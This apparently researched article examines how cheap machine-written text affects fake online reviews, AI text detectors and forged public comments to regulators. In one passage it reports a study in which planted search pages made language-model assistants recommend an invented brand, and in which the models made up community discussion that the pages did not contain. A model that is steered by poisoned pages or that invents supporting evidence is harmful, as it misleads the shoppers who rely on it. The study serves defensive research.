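| Detector | Human reviews flagged | AI reviews missed | Correct flags if 3% are AI | Correct flags if 0.5% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
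| Pangram | 0.5% | 0.4% | 86% | 50% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 1.0% | 64% | 23% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 3.3% | 56% | 17% |
| RoBERTa | 31% | 34% | 6% | 1% |

These figures overstate the products' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas set each threshold using the same texts on which they measured the errors. They are also imprecise because the test used 200 human reviews, so a rate of 0.5 percent is a single review. For reviews of under 50 words, where Pangram's false-positive rate was 1.9 percent, the share of its flags that are correct falls to 62 percent in the 3 percent case and 21 percent in the other.

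The consequences depend on what an institution does with flagged text. A shop that deleted every flagged review would, in the first example, remove 9,700 that people had written themselves. If it only looked more closely at the accounts behind the flagged reviews, it would have about 38,000 cases to check instead of a million, with little harm to honest customers. The errors also fall unevenly. *How Short Is Too Short?* points out that detectors are known to flag non-native speakers' own writing as machine-generated.

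### AI-written and fake

The calculation so far counts AI-written reviews as fake. The UK Department for Business and Trade, whose definition Meng and colleagues cite, considers a review fake if it reflects no genuine experience of the product and aims to mislead. By that definition, a person can write a fake review by hand, and a satisfied customer can use a chatbot to turn rough notes into a genuine one.

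Plenty of ordinary writing now involves AI. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Pew Research Center, reports that around half of US adults say they use chatbots and 24 percent use them daily. The team ran 490,000 English-language web pages from the past five years through Open Pangram, a downloadable version of the Pangram detector. In the July 2026 sample, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 percent. In samples from 2026, the share was about 10 percent on .com addresses, 4.6 percent on .org, and around 1 percent on .edu and .gov.

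The 35 percent figure is less certain than the 10 percent figure, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date that software can read, and those pages may not be typical. But Dolezal and colleagues also found about 35 percent for websites that were new in mid-2025, using different data and the commercial version of Pangram.

Pew Research Center's methodology reports that the detector Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. People must have written nearly all of those older pages, which suggests a false positive rate of about 1 percent. An error this small has little effect on an estimate of the overall share of AI text. If the detector flags 1 percent of human pages and catches every AI page, a measured 10 percent means a true share of (0.10 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 9 percent. This correction can't show whether a particular page was flagged by mistake.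 Detectors are therefore much better at estimating how much AI text a website or comment file contains than at deciding which entries to throw out.

Detectors can be more likely to flag honest writers who use AI for help than forgers. Karr and colleagues took abstracts from 2013 to 2015, none of which Pangram or GPTZero had flagged, and had a model improve the prose, with instructions that required some rewording beyond grammar fixes. Pangram then flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80 and 49 percent. These abstracts were far more likely to be flagged than entirely AI-written ones that had been put through the rewriting tool. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), which used detector versions from early 2025, found that after extremely minor AI edits, Pangram flagged 43 percent of human texts and GPTZero 65 percent.

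Some detectors offer a "mixed" verdict for text that combines human and AI writing, but they apply it differently. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested peer reviews that people had written and a model had polished. Pangram classed 75 percent of them as human and GPTZero 10.5 percent. An institution that treats "mixed" as AI to be safe will wrongly flag more people. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false-positive rate on college application essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI and accepted less certain ones.

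Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not solve the problem. Suppose a million reviews include 30,000 fakes, all AI-written, and 10 percent of the 970,000 genuine customers also used a chatbot to write theirs. The detector would correctly flag 127,000 reviews as AI-written, but fewer than a quarter of them would be fake. If a seller typed thirty fake reviews himself, the detector would correctly classify them all as human-written, and the shop would still count him as thirty customers.

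## How far has cheap text damaged online reviews?

Sellers bought fake reviews in bulk before language models could write them. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied the trade by sending research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020 the assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. On an average day in 2020 the researchers found about 23 groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day. Facebook periodically deleted groups, but they quickly re-emerged.

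### What a fake review cost before language models

A group member bought the product on Amazon and left a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the price. For about 15 percent of products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. Sellers recruited only people in the United States who had reviewed other products. Amazon labelled their reviews "Verified Purchase" because they had bought the product, but the label can't show that the seller refunded them.

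The purchase was the main cost. The products had a mean price of $33. If a seller loses $10 of that to fees and postage, as in the earlier kettle example, and the item cost $8 to make, each review costs the seller $18 after the refund. The commission, averaged over all products, adds 94 cents, or about 5 percent of the total. Even if the commission paid only for the writing, free text generation would save the seller at most 94 cents per review.

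Sellers gained a lot from buying reviews. In the weeks after they began recruiting reviewers, the average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, although the reviewers' own purchases account for some of the increase. Since other things may change when sellers start buying reviews, He and colleagues also studied a short period in which Amazon abruptly changed how it deleted reviews. They found that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

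Once sellers stopped buying fake reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 percent. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of ratings were one-star two months later. These findings are evidence against some economists' argument that fake reviews could work like advertising, which good new products use to get noticed.

Language models do not seem to have changed the trade in paid reviews much. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers still using Facebook to exchange free products or commissions for five-star reviews.

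### How many fakes it takes to move a rating

Suppose a product has n reviews with an average of r stars. The number of false five-star reviews that will raise the average to T is

k = n × (T − r) / (5 − T)

A product with 50 reviews averaging 3.8 stars needs 50 × 0.5 / 0.7, or 36, false five-star reviews to reach 4.3. A product with 5,000 reviews needs about 3,570. At $19 each, the first campaign costs about $680 and the second about $68,000. The products that He and colleagues caught were mostly closer to the first case, with a median of 45 reviews. The calculation is a little more complicated on real sites. Trustpilot, for example, also takes the age and number of reviews into account.

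Lowering a rating takes far fewer reviews than raising it, because a one-star review is 3.3 stars below an average of 4.3, while a five-star review is only 1.2 above an average of 3.8. Sixteen false one-star reviews would therefore undo the effect of the 36. On Amazon, though, an attacker who wants the "Verified Purchase" label has to buy the rival's product, and the rival keeps the money. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, attribute the scarcity of fake complaints on Amazon to this sort of cost and to the large number of sellers. With so many sellers, most of the benefit from hurting one rival would presumably go to the others.

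Sites that accept reviews without a purchase have no such protection. Walsh's *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes an investigation that the UK consumer group Which? carried out before ChatGPT. Its researchers invented a company and bought reviews from a broker, in a market where prices started at £4. Within three weeks, 19 five-star reviews had given the company a Trustpilot score of 4.6, compared with a category average of 3.6. Two of the reviewers had posted the same French text, which said that the company and its reviews were fake. The campaign succeeded even with reviews like these, so better writing would have added little.

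Walsh also spoke to a sole trader whose Facebook rating fell from five stars to below three after eleven false negative reviews. If the rating was a simple average and all eleven reviewers gave one star, he had at most ten reviews before the attack. Such attacks have since become a form of extortion. In the Google announcement *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, Samantaray (2026) mentions scammers who demand payment for removing fake one-star reviews. Language models could matter more here than in the refund trade, because small businesses have few reviews and the attacker does not have to buy anything.

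### How many reviews are fake now

Pangram, whose detector did well in the tests described earlier, has estimated what share of Amazon reviews are AI-written. The company sells detection, so it benefits if the problem looks large. It ran its detector on 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 best-selling products and flagged 909 of them, or 3 percent, with high confidence (Spero 2025, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*). If the detector wrongly flags 0.5 percent of human reviews, as Jabarian and Imas measured, the true share is about 2.5 percent. If it wrongly flags 1.9 percent, the rate they found for short reviews, the true share is a little over 1 percent.

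The flagged reviews are not necessarily fake. The "Verified Purchase" label appeared on 93 percent of them, but both refunded reviewers and honest customers who used a chatbot could have it. Some may be promotional, since 74 percent of the flagged reviews gave five stars, compared with 59 percent of the rest. If honest chatbot users rate products as other customers do and every fake gives five stars, fakes would have to make up about 37 percent of the flagged reviews, or about 1 percent of the whole sample, to produce this gap. This is a rough guess, since customers who use a chatbot may rate differently from others.

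The figure is probably lower than it would be for Amazon as a whole because the sample was drawn from best sellers. A product with thousands of reviews gains little from a few dozen fakes, and the products that would gain more were mostly outside the sample.

Zhai and Ching's data provide a second estimate, which does not depend on recognising AI text. In September 2025 they collected products from the first seven pages of results for 163 popular Amazon searches, along with grades from RateBud, a commercial site that rates the credibility of a product's reviews using signs such as their timing and the reviewers' histories. Of the 16,713 graded products, 3.4 percent had a D or an F, which the researchers treat as suspicious, and another 7.9 percent had a C. The grades are predictions, and the percentages are shares of products, not reviews. Neither estimate shows that fake reviews have become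 more common since language models arrived, because neither includes a comparable earlier figure.

### Why removal counts do not settle it

The platforms' own figures are much larger. Amazon gave exact numbers for the three years before 2025, but its *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* gives none for 2025. Trustpilot (2026) released its 2025 count in November 2026. Trustpilot's 2024 figures come from 9Colonne's *Trustpilot AI powered software scores major win against fake reviews*, and its 2025 share comes from NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026).

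| Platform | Year | Reviews blocked or removed | Share of reviews received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2022 | more than 200 million | not given |
| Amazon | 2023 | more than 250 million | not given |
| Amazon | 2024 | more than 275 million | not given |
| Amazon | 2025 | "hundreds of millions" | not given |
| Google Maps | 2025 | more than 292 million | a little over a fifth |
| Trustpilot | 2024 | 4.5 million | 7.4% |
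| Trustpilot | 2025 | 7.8 million | more than 10% |

The Google share is calculated from two totals that Samantaray gives. One is the more than a billion reviews Google published that year, and the other covers every review that broke Google's policies, fake or not.

Trustpilot's count of removed fakes rose by 73 percent in a year. People could have submitted many more fakes, Trustpilot could have got better at catching them, or both. If a platform catches a share c of its fakes, the number that remain is the number removed multiplied by (1 − c)/c. With 7.8 million removed, a catch rate of 90 percent leaves about 870,000 fakes online, and a catch rate of 50 percent leaves another 7.8 million. A platform cannot work out c from its own removals, because c also depends on how many fakes it missed.

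Researchers can estimate the share of fake reviews that a platform catches if they identify the fakes independently. Zhai and Ching report that by 2023 Amazon had removed about 36 percent of the fake reviews that earlier studies had identified. Those reviews had all passed Amazon's checks before publication, so its overall catch rate must be higher. In a study by He and colleagues, Amazon eventually deleted 43 percent of the reviews on products whose sellers were buying reviews. It also deleted 23 percent on comparable products whose sellers were not seen buying any, and some of those reviews may have been honest.

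Amazon was also slow to delete reviews, and most of the benefit had come by the time it acted. The median deleted review had been up for 53 days, while half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less.

Outsiders can check only the reviews that disappear after publication. *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days* (Rijo, 2026) takes its title from the main result of a study of 2.7 million reviews. Google rejects about a fifth of submissions, so the 1.95% figure suggests that it stops most of the rejected reviews before anyone sees them. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the blocked reviews were honest.

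### When software reads the reviews

Many shoppers no longer read the reviews. Amazon introduced AI-written summaries in August 2023 and displays them above the reviews. According to Zhai and Ching, the software first finds keywords that many reviews mention, such as "battery life". It then checks whether the reviews that mention each keyword are positive about it, and a small language model turns the results into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the keywords don't affect the summary, though they still count towards the average rating.

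Zhai and Ching argue that fake reviews get extra weight because they resemble each other. People paid to praise a product they haven't used tend to mention the same generic merits. In a set of archived Amazon reviews, the fakes averaged 61 words and the others 45, and the fakes were more similar to each other. When the researchers grouped the reviews by theme, 50 percent of the fakes and 42 percent of the others fell into a group. At those rates, if 20 of a product's 100 reviews were fake, fakes would make up about 23 percent of the reviews that count, those in a group, which is a fairly small distortion.

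Amazon's summaries show a larger gap. The keywords covered 74 percent of reviews for products with a RateBud grade of C or worse and 40 percent for the others. This measure counts a review twice if it mentions two keywords, and it compares whole products without showing which of their reviews are fake. But the researchers also checked expensive products, which should have fewer fakes because refunds cost more, and there the difference between Amazon's own goods and those of other sellers disappeared. Summaries of suspicious products were also more positive than the products' star ratings would predict. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales ranks of suspicious products improved by around 20 percent, while those of goods sold by Amazon itself worsened by around 10 percent.

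Paid people wrote most of the fake reviews in the archived set. Language models could make fakes more varied, which would reduce the fakes' advantage in the summaries, or longer, which would increase it. Nobody has yet measured which effect is stronger.

The distortion may be far greater when a chatbot recommends products after searching the web. In March 2026 a Chinese state television programme showed commercial operators planting fake reviews online and getting an invented brand into the top recommendations of Chinese AI assistants within hours. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested how easily this works. They saved ten search results for each of 225 real products, changed only the leading brand on some of the pages, replacing it with one that does not exist, and asked twelve language models for a recommendation.

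With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the invented brand in 13 to 74 percent of cases, and 43 percent on average. Altering only the top result was enough in 2 to 27 percent of cases. In the six models with downloadable weights, the same page in second place or lower was enough only 1 to 4 percent of the time. When no pages were altered, no model recommended an invented brand in 275 attempts.

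The models recommended the invented brand less often in categories where they already had information about the real brands. They recommended it in 23 percent of cases for phones and computers and in 82 percent for restaurants. When they recommended it, their answers referred to things like community discussion up to eleven times as often as when they didn't, even though the altered pages contained no such discussion. A seller who fools a model may therefore not need to fake community discussion, because the model sometimes makes it up.

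None of the four defences that Luo and Chen tried worked well. Telling the models to be sceptical raised the attack's success rate by an average of 24 points across the six commercial models. Two filters that looked for agreement stopped many of the fakes but also suppressed 52 to 79 percent of the legitimate recommendations. Ranking pages by credibility helped every model but removed only a sixth of the fakes.

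The experiment assumes that the attacker has already got a page to the top of the search results, which is normally the hard part. But for more than half of the queries, the top result was on a forum, blog or similar site where anyone with an account can write. Such a page ranks highly because of the site's reputation, which the attacker didn't have to build. More capable models have come out since, but greater capability didn't guarantee better resistance in this test, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was fooled about three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

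### What the law adds to the bill

In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission issued a rule against fake reviews. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the rule bans businesses from writing, buying or publishing reviews whose author does not exist, never used the product or misrepresents the experience. It also bans rewards that depend on a review being positive or negative, such as refunds for five-star reviews. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, though Consumer Reports notes that these are for knowing offenders. The rule covers AI-generated fakes but does not ban honest AI-generated reviews, although Spero calls all AI-generated reviews illegal.

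For more than a year after the rule took effect in October 2024, the FTC's only known action under it was to send warning letters to ten companies. It brought its first case in April 2026 against TruHeight, which sold supplements it claimed would make children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written some of the reviews and that customers had received free products or discounts for five stars. The final order set a judgment of $4 million, of which the company and its two principals must pay $750,000 because they could not afford the rest. The order also covers false health claims, so the judgment is not for fake reviews alone. A second case followed in May against a home repair company that, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, had posted and bought five-star reviews for local businesses that did not exist.

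In the largest settlement, the fashion retailer Shein agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million without admitting liability (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The allegation about reviews was that Shein had suppressed negative ones rather than generated fake ones. The settlement also covers late deliveries and the origin of its cotton.

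The FTC also tried to act against a company that supplied the text, accusing the AI writing service Rytr in 2024 of letting subscribers generate false reviews. The final order, approved by three votes to two, barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside by two votes to none, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024, was by then chairman. The reversal makes little difference to the cost of a fake review, because any general chatbot can write one.

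The UK has gone further on paper. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

A US seller who buys reviews risks a large penalty, but the FTC has brought very few cases. If a court treated each of the 36 reviews in the earlier example as a separate violation and imposed the maximum for each, the penalty would be $1.9 million. A one in 2,800 chance of paying that would double the expected cost of the campaign. But if 10,000 sellers buy reviews and the agency makes two of them pay $750,000 apiece every year, the expected penalty is $150 a year per seller, less than a quarter of what the 36 reviews cost. It would be lower for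 a seller abroad or one with little money to lose, and almost none of the sellers in the Facebook groups were well-known brands.

Amazon could raise the expected penalty for buying reviews more easily than a court could, since it already knows which products had suspicious reviews deleted. Sherry He and colleagues did not see it ban sellers or remove products for buying reviews, and the products kept their improved position in search results for months after Amazon had deleted many of the fakes. The researchers suggest lowering a product in the search results when its fake reviews are deleted, which could make a profitable campaign highly unprofitable.

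## What happens when public bodies count comments, letters and signatures?

Officials received millions of fake comments before language models could write a convincing letter. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million public comments, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake.

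### Eighteen million fakes without a language model

Fake comments came from both sides. Broadband companies funded a $4.2 million campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. The campaign's marketing firms were supposed to recruit supporters with offers such as gift cards, but they mostly attached names and addresses they already held to comments those people had never seen. James found no evidence that the broadband companies knew. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to file 7.7 million comments under invented names. James could not identify the source of another 1.6 million with invented names. Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018) mentions that some comments used dead people's names.

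The industry paid about 50 cents per comment and the student paid almost nothing. The comments didn't need to be well written because nobody checked the names. Pew Research Center analysed the file in 2017 and found that only 6 percent of the comments were unique. The repetition did not keep the fake comments out, but it let outsiders see that a few campaigns had written most of the file.

*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) describes how Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used the early language model GPT-2 to write comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid health programme. His software filed 1,001 comments on a federal website over four days, 55 percent of the 1,810 received. He then withdrew them. When he showed 108 people a mixture of his comments and genuine ones, they classified half correctly,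 no better than guessing.

### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

The best-known case since then is in Southern California, where the South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people. Its staff spent nearly two years on rules that would have set sales targets for electric heating and charged manufacturers a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters. They expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually gets no more than five comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. In June 2025 it rejected them by seven votes to five.

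Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a Washington firm that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick and has not said who paid for the campaign. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said that it had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. To account for the emails, about 4 percent of those people would have had to send one. That is possible for a campaign about household costs, but only CiviClick's records could confirm it.

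Klink said in a sponsored magazine article that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and reached its targets early. A supplier that guarantees numbers has a reason to invent some of them, as the marketing firms did in 2017, but no public evidence shows that CiviClick did so. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the district's staff noticed an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. They also noticed several emails sent from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. The shared address is weaker evidence, because a platform that sends letters on its users' behalf could produce the same pattern.

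It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the comments. Clevinger denies that CiviClick used it in this campaign, although he confirms that the firm offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district never definitively concluded that the comments were AI-generated. The case has nevertheless become the standard example of AI-written public comment, and politicians and campaigners have cited it as 20,000 AI-written comments.

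Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, and two members changing sides would have reversed it. But almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. Nobody can separate the effect of the emails from the effect of these other pressures.

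In March 2026, 22 state and local politicians asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote that month. A legislative committee's analysis from June, the fullest official account since then, does not mention one.

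### What a sample of senders can establish

The district's staff tried to settle the matter by writing to 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who answered, two said they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it.

Contacting a random sample is a sound way to audit a comment file. If all 172 people had answered, the district could have estimated the share of stolen names to within about 7.5 percentage points, whether the file held 20,000 emails or 20 million. But only five answered, and three of them denied sending the email. That gives an estimate of 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 15 to 95 percent, and even that interval assumes the five were typical. People whose names were stolen may be more eager to reply than people who sent their own emails, or they may take the question for a scam and delete it. The forged share of the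 sample could be anywhere from 2 percent, if everyone who stayed silent had written their own email, to 99 percent, if none of them had.

The audit was better suited to showing that forgery had occurred. If a share f of the names is stolen and a share r of the victims reply, the chance that m enquiries bring at least one denial is

1 − (1 − f × r)^m

If half the names are stolen and 3 percent of victims reply, 172 enquiries have a 93 percent chance of producing at least one denial. If 1 percent of the names are stolen, the chance falls to 5 percent, though it would be 82 percent if every victim replied. Writing to all 20,000 senders would have cost almost nothing and, at the same response rate, produced about 580 replies. Telephoning a few hundred would have taken longer but reduced non-response bias. An email enquiry also works only if the address belongs to the person named, because a forger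 who supplied the address would receive the enquiry instead.

### Stolen names and generated words

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business-backed group called the Common Sense Coalition used another platform, Speak4, to email members of the regional air board directly. The emails asked the agency to study the economic impact of air rules, which the law already required it to do. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents’ Identities*, a press release from environmental groups, states that a watchdog organisation obtained 85 of the emails through a records request. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of them, or 12 percent, were sent in people's names without their consent. Speak4 advertises AI features, but nobody has shown what role they played in this campaign.

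*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports Chevron's payment and says the group claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay. In November 2026 the Bay Area Air District's board kept its rule phasing out gas water heaters but postponed it by a year, to January 2028, and added exemptions for poorer owners and difficult buildings. *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (Bay Area Air District, 2026) attributes the changes to concerns about cost and installation, and again nobody can tell how much the emails contributed.

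In 2025, CiviClick's platform sent emails in North Carolina supporting a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied, believing the emails came from constituents, but the people they reached had not sent the messages and did not know what the commissioners were talking about.

The best-documented case involved no known use of AI. Project Jupiter, a data centre being developed in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI, needs an air quality permit. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission*, interviewed three people whom canvassers in Project Jupiter T-shirts had approached at petrol stations and shops. All three said they had expressed doubts or opposition, then given an email address to receive more information. Soon afterwards they got emails thanking them for their comments, and identical letters of support appeared under their names. Oracle says it does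 not authorise comments without a resident's consent.

The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then examined all 17,419 comments on the permit. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* that he found about 60 percent were the same favourable form letter, filed from some 9,000 internet addresses. About 4,700 more, most of them against the permit, came from just 17 addresses, an average of roughly 276 each. Another 22 bore the names of officials, local governments and organisations but came from one computer. Without the form letters and the comments from the 17 addresses, about 2,400 comments remain.

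Some of the comments set aside may still be genuine. People can sign a form letter and mean it, and a campaign group may file all its members' letters from one address. Torrez wrote that his letter "does not establish who is responsible for any particular comment". His review still found far more possibly fraudulent comments than complaints had. By August, people had reported only about 42, or 0.2 percent of the file, since victims cannot report letters they don't know about.

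A campaign in Knoxville, Tennessee, instead paired real names with machine-written text. In July 2026, a non-profit working with Flock, a maker of number-plate cameras, texted residents to offer AI help with writing to officials. Sledge (2026), in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, describes a mother of four who noticed that she would get a draft only if she said she supported the cameras. She wrote her own angry email, and the county commission voted to cancel the contract.

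Helping only one side write letters can distort a count even without fake identities. Suppose 300 of 1,000 residents favour the cameras, 700 oppose them, and 1 percent of each group would normally write to officials. If a ready-made draft raises that share to 10 percent among supporters only, officials receive 30 letters in favour and 7 against. About 81 percent of the letters then favour the cameras, although 70 percent of residents oppose them.

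| Case | Names | Words | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC, 2017 | Nearly 18 million invented or used without consent | Mostly copied templates | Rules repealed |
| Southern California, 2025 | 3 of 5 who replied denied writing | Disputed; the firm denies using AI | Rules rejected, 7–5 |
| North Carolina, 2025 | Constituents of two commissioners denied writing | AI's role unknown | Not known to have turned on the emails |
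| Bay Area, 2025–26 | At least 10 of 85 used without consent | AI's role unknown | Rule kept but delayed a year |
| New Mexico, 2026 | Residents and officials denied writing | One form letter, about 10,000 times | Permit pending in October 2026 |
| Knoxville, 2026 | Residents who chose to write | AI drafts for supporters only | Contract cancelled |

No one has shown that a language model wrote the letters in any of the cases with forged names. The hard part for the forgers was getting lists of real people, which came from marketing databases and canvassers and which language models do not supply. A model could, however, write a different letter for each stolen name. New Mexico's investigators would then not have had the block of 10,000 identical comments they started from, though they would still have had the internet addresses.

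### Weighing arguments and counting heads

In principle, the number of comments should matter little to a US federal agency. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency to let the public submit "written data, views, or arguments" and to consider what is relevant in them. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that agencies must respond to significant comments. A court can strike down a rule because the agency ignored one good objection, and that objection has the same legal force however many people made it. Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman in 2017, said that the number of comments mattered less than their substance.

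Many decisions don't fit that model. The Southern California board is made up of elected officials and appointees, who have political reasons to care what residents want. In New Mexico, the number of comments can affect the procedure, since Torrez asked for a ruling on whether the suspect ones should count in "determining significant public interest".

The number of letters also used to indicate how much effort people had made. If 20,000 people each spent twenty minutes on a letter, they spent more than 6,600 hours in total, and a politician could reasonably infer that many of them would remember the issue at the next election. If a platform drafts the letter and each sender spends ten seconds approving it, the total is about 56 hours. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public engagement relies on this friction and that AI can reduce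 the effort to zero. Real senders still express a view, but each letter then means little more than a petition signature.

### Do legislators notice?

*The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) reports a 2020 field experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators across the United States. The emails took positions on six issues, including gun control, health care and taxes. Politically engaged students wrote some of them, and GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, generated the others. The researchers counted replies, reasoning that an office would be less likely to answer if it suspected a machine had written the email.

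Legislators' offices answered 17.3 percent of the human emails and 15.4 percent of the generated ones. The difference is statistically significant but small, about one fewer reply for every 53 emails. On gun control and health care there was almost no difference. At the prices given earlier for the text alone, a reply cost about $19 with a human writer and would cost about 13 cents with a current top model.

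A reply is a weak measure of influence. An office can answer an email without the legislator changing any view, and more than four fifths of the emails got no reply, so their effect is unknown. The emails also arrived a few at a time. A legislator who received 5,000 in a week might become suspicious or might conclude that the district was angry, and the experiment cannot show which. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, so the small gap in reply rates has probably closed.

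### What agencies and lawmakers have done

In *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, suggested software that groups duplicate comments, so that staff can read each text once, and tests that distinguish people from simple bots on comment websites. It also advised agencies to let people whose names appear on comments they did not write ask for the comments to be removed or made anonymous. These measures suit the problem as it was in 2017, but grouping software saves less time when every letter is different. The removal procedure helps people only if they discover that their names were used.

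New Mexico's environment department now automatically emails anyone who comments with an address, asking them to confirm the comment or report that they did not authorise it, according to Source NM's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). This would have alerted the residents whom the canvassers met, because their addresses were real. For comments already received, Torrez asked the department to preserve internet addresses and submission times, mark the suspect comments as unverified, and consider reopening the comment period if it cannot verify them. The Southern California district is considering a secure portal with human verification.

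California also passed a law, SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 after votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026). Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), provides that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's main laws on meetings, records and rulemaking. It forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own submissions if the volume is roughly what one person would ordinarily produce.

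The law may not reach the cases that inspired it, because it bans only deception that uses AI. If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban would not have applied to any forged emails in Southern California, and it would not apply to New Mexico's form letters either, although laws on identity theft or fraud might. The law also lets agencies check for AI with the detection tools that an earlier act requires large AI developers to offer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, so they would not help with an email. Text detectors would make the errors described earlier and would flag honest people who used a chatbot. The committee also said that no agency currently treats AI as a person, so the effect of the definition is unclear.

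Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. Their main objection was that officials would have to question commenters to decide whether a comment came from a machine, although Californians may speak at local meetings without giving their real name. They also feared that an agency could declare an inconvenient critic to be an AI. Kelly Hickler, a planner who advises on public engagement, worries that demands for personal data will discourage genuine commenters, and prefers light checks such as asking for a ZIP code. A ZIP code can help identify comments from elsewhere, but it won't stop a forger who has a list of local addresses.

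Officials could give more weight to people who attend in person, because they are much harder to fake. But Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, cites a study of 115 Californian cities in which speakers at hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than their neighbours. Online comments allow carers, shift workers and people with disabilities to take part, and going back to in-person comment would exclude many of them again. Sanchez considers a ballot the best-verified form of public comment, because officials register each voter and count each vote once, but he does not think a yes-or-no vote can settle matters like noise limits or water supply.

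### AI on the citizen's side

Supporters of wider participation see some benefit in cheap text generation. The Assembly committee noted that AI helps people draft comments and prepare testimony, especially those who face barriers to participation. In Britain, a couple from Kent built a service called Objector after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours objecting to the conversion of a building near their home into a mosque. Objector scans a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objection and drafts the letter. A planning authority has to judge such a letter on its grounds, and a resident without a lawyer can now find the relevant ones. California's legislature nevertheless cited this kind of service in SB 1159 as a threat to public agencies.

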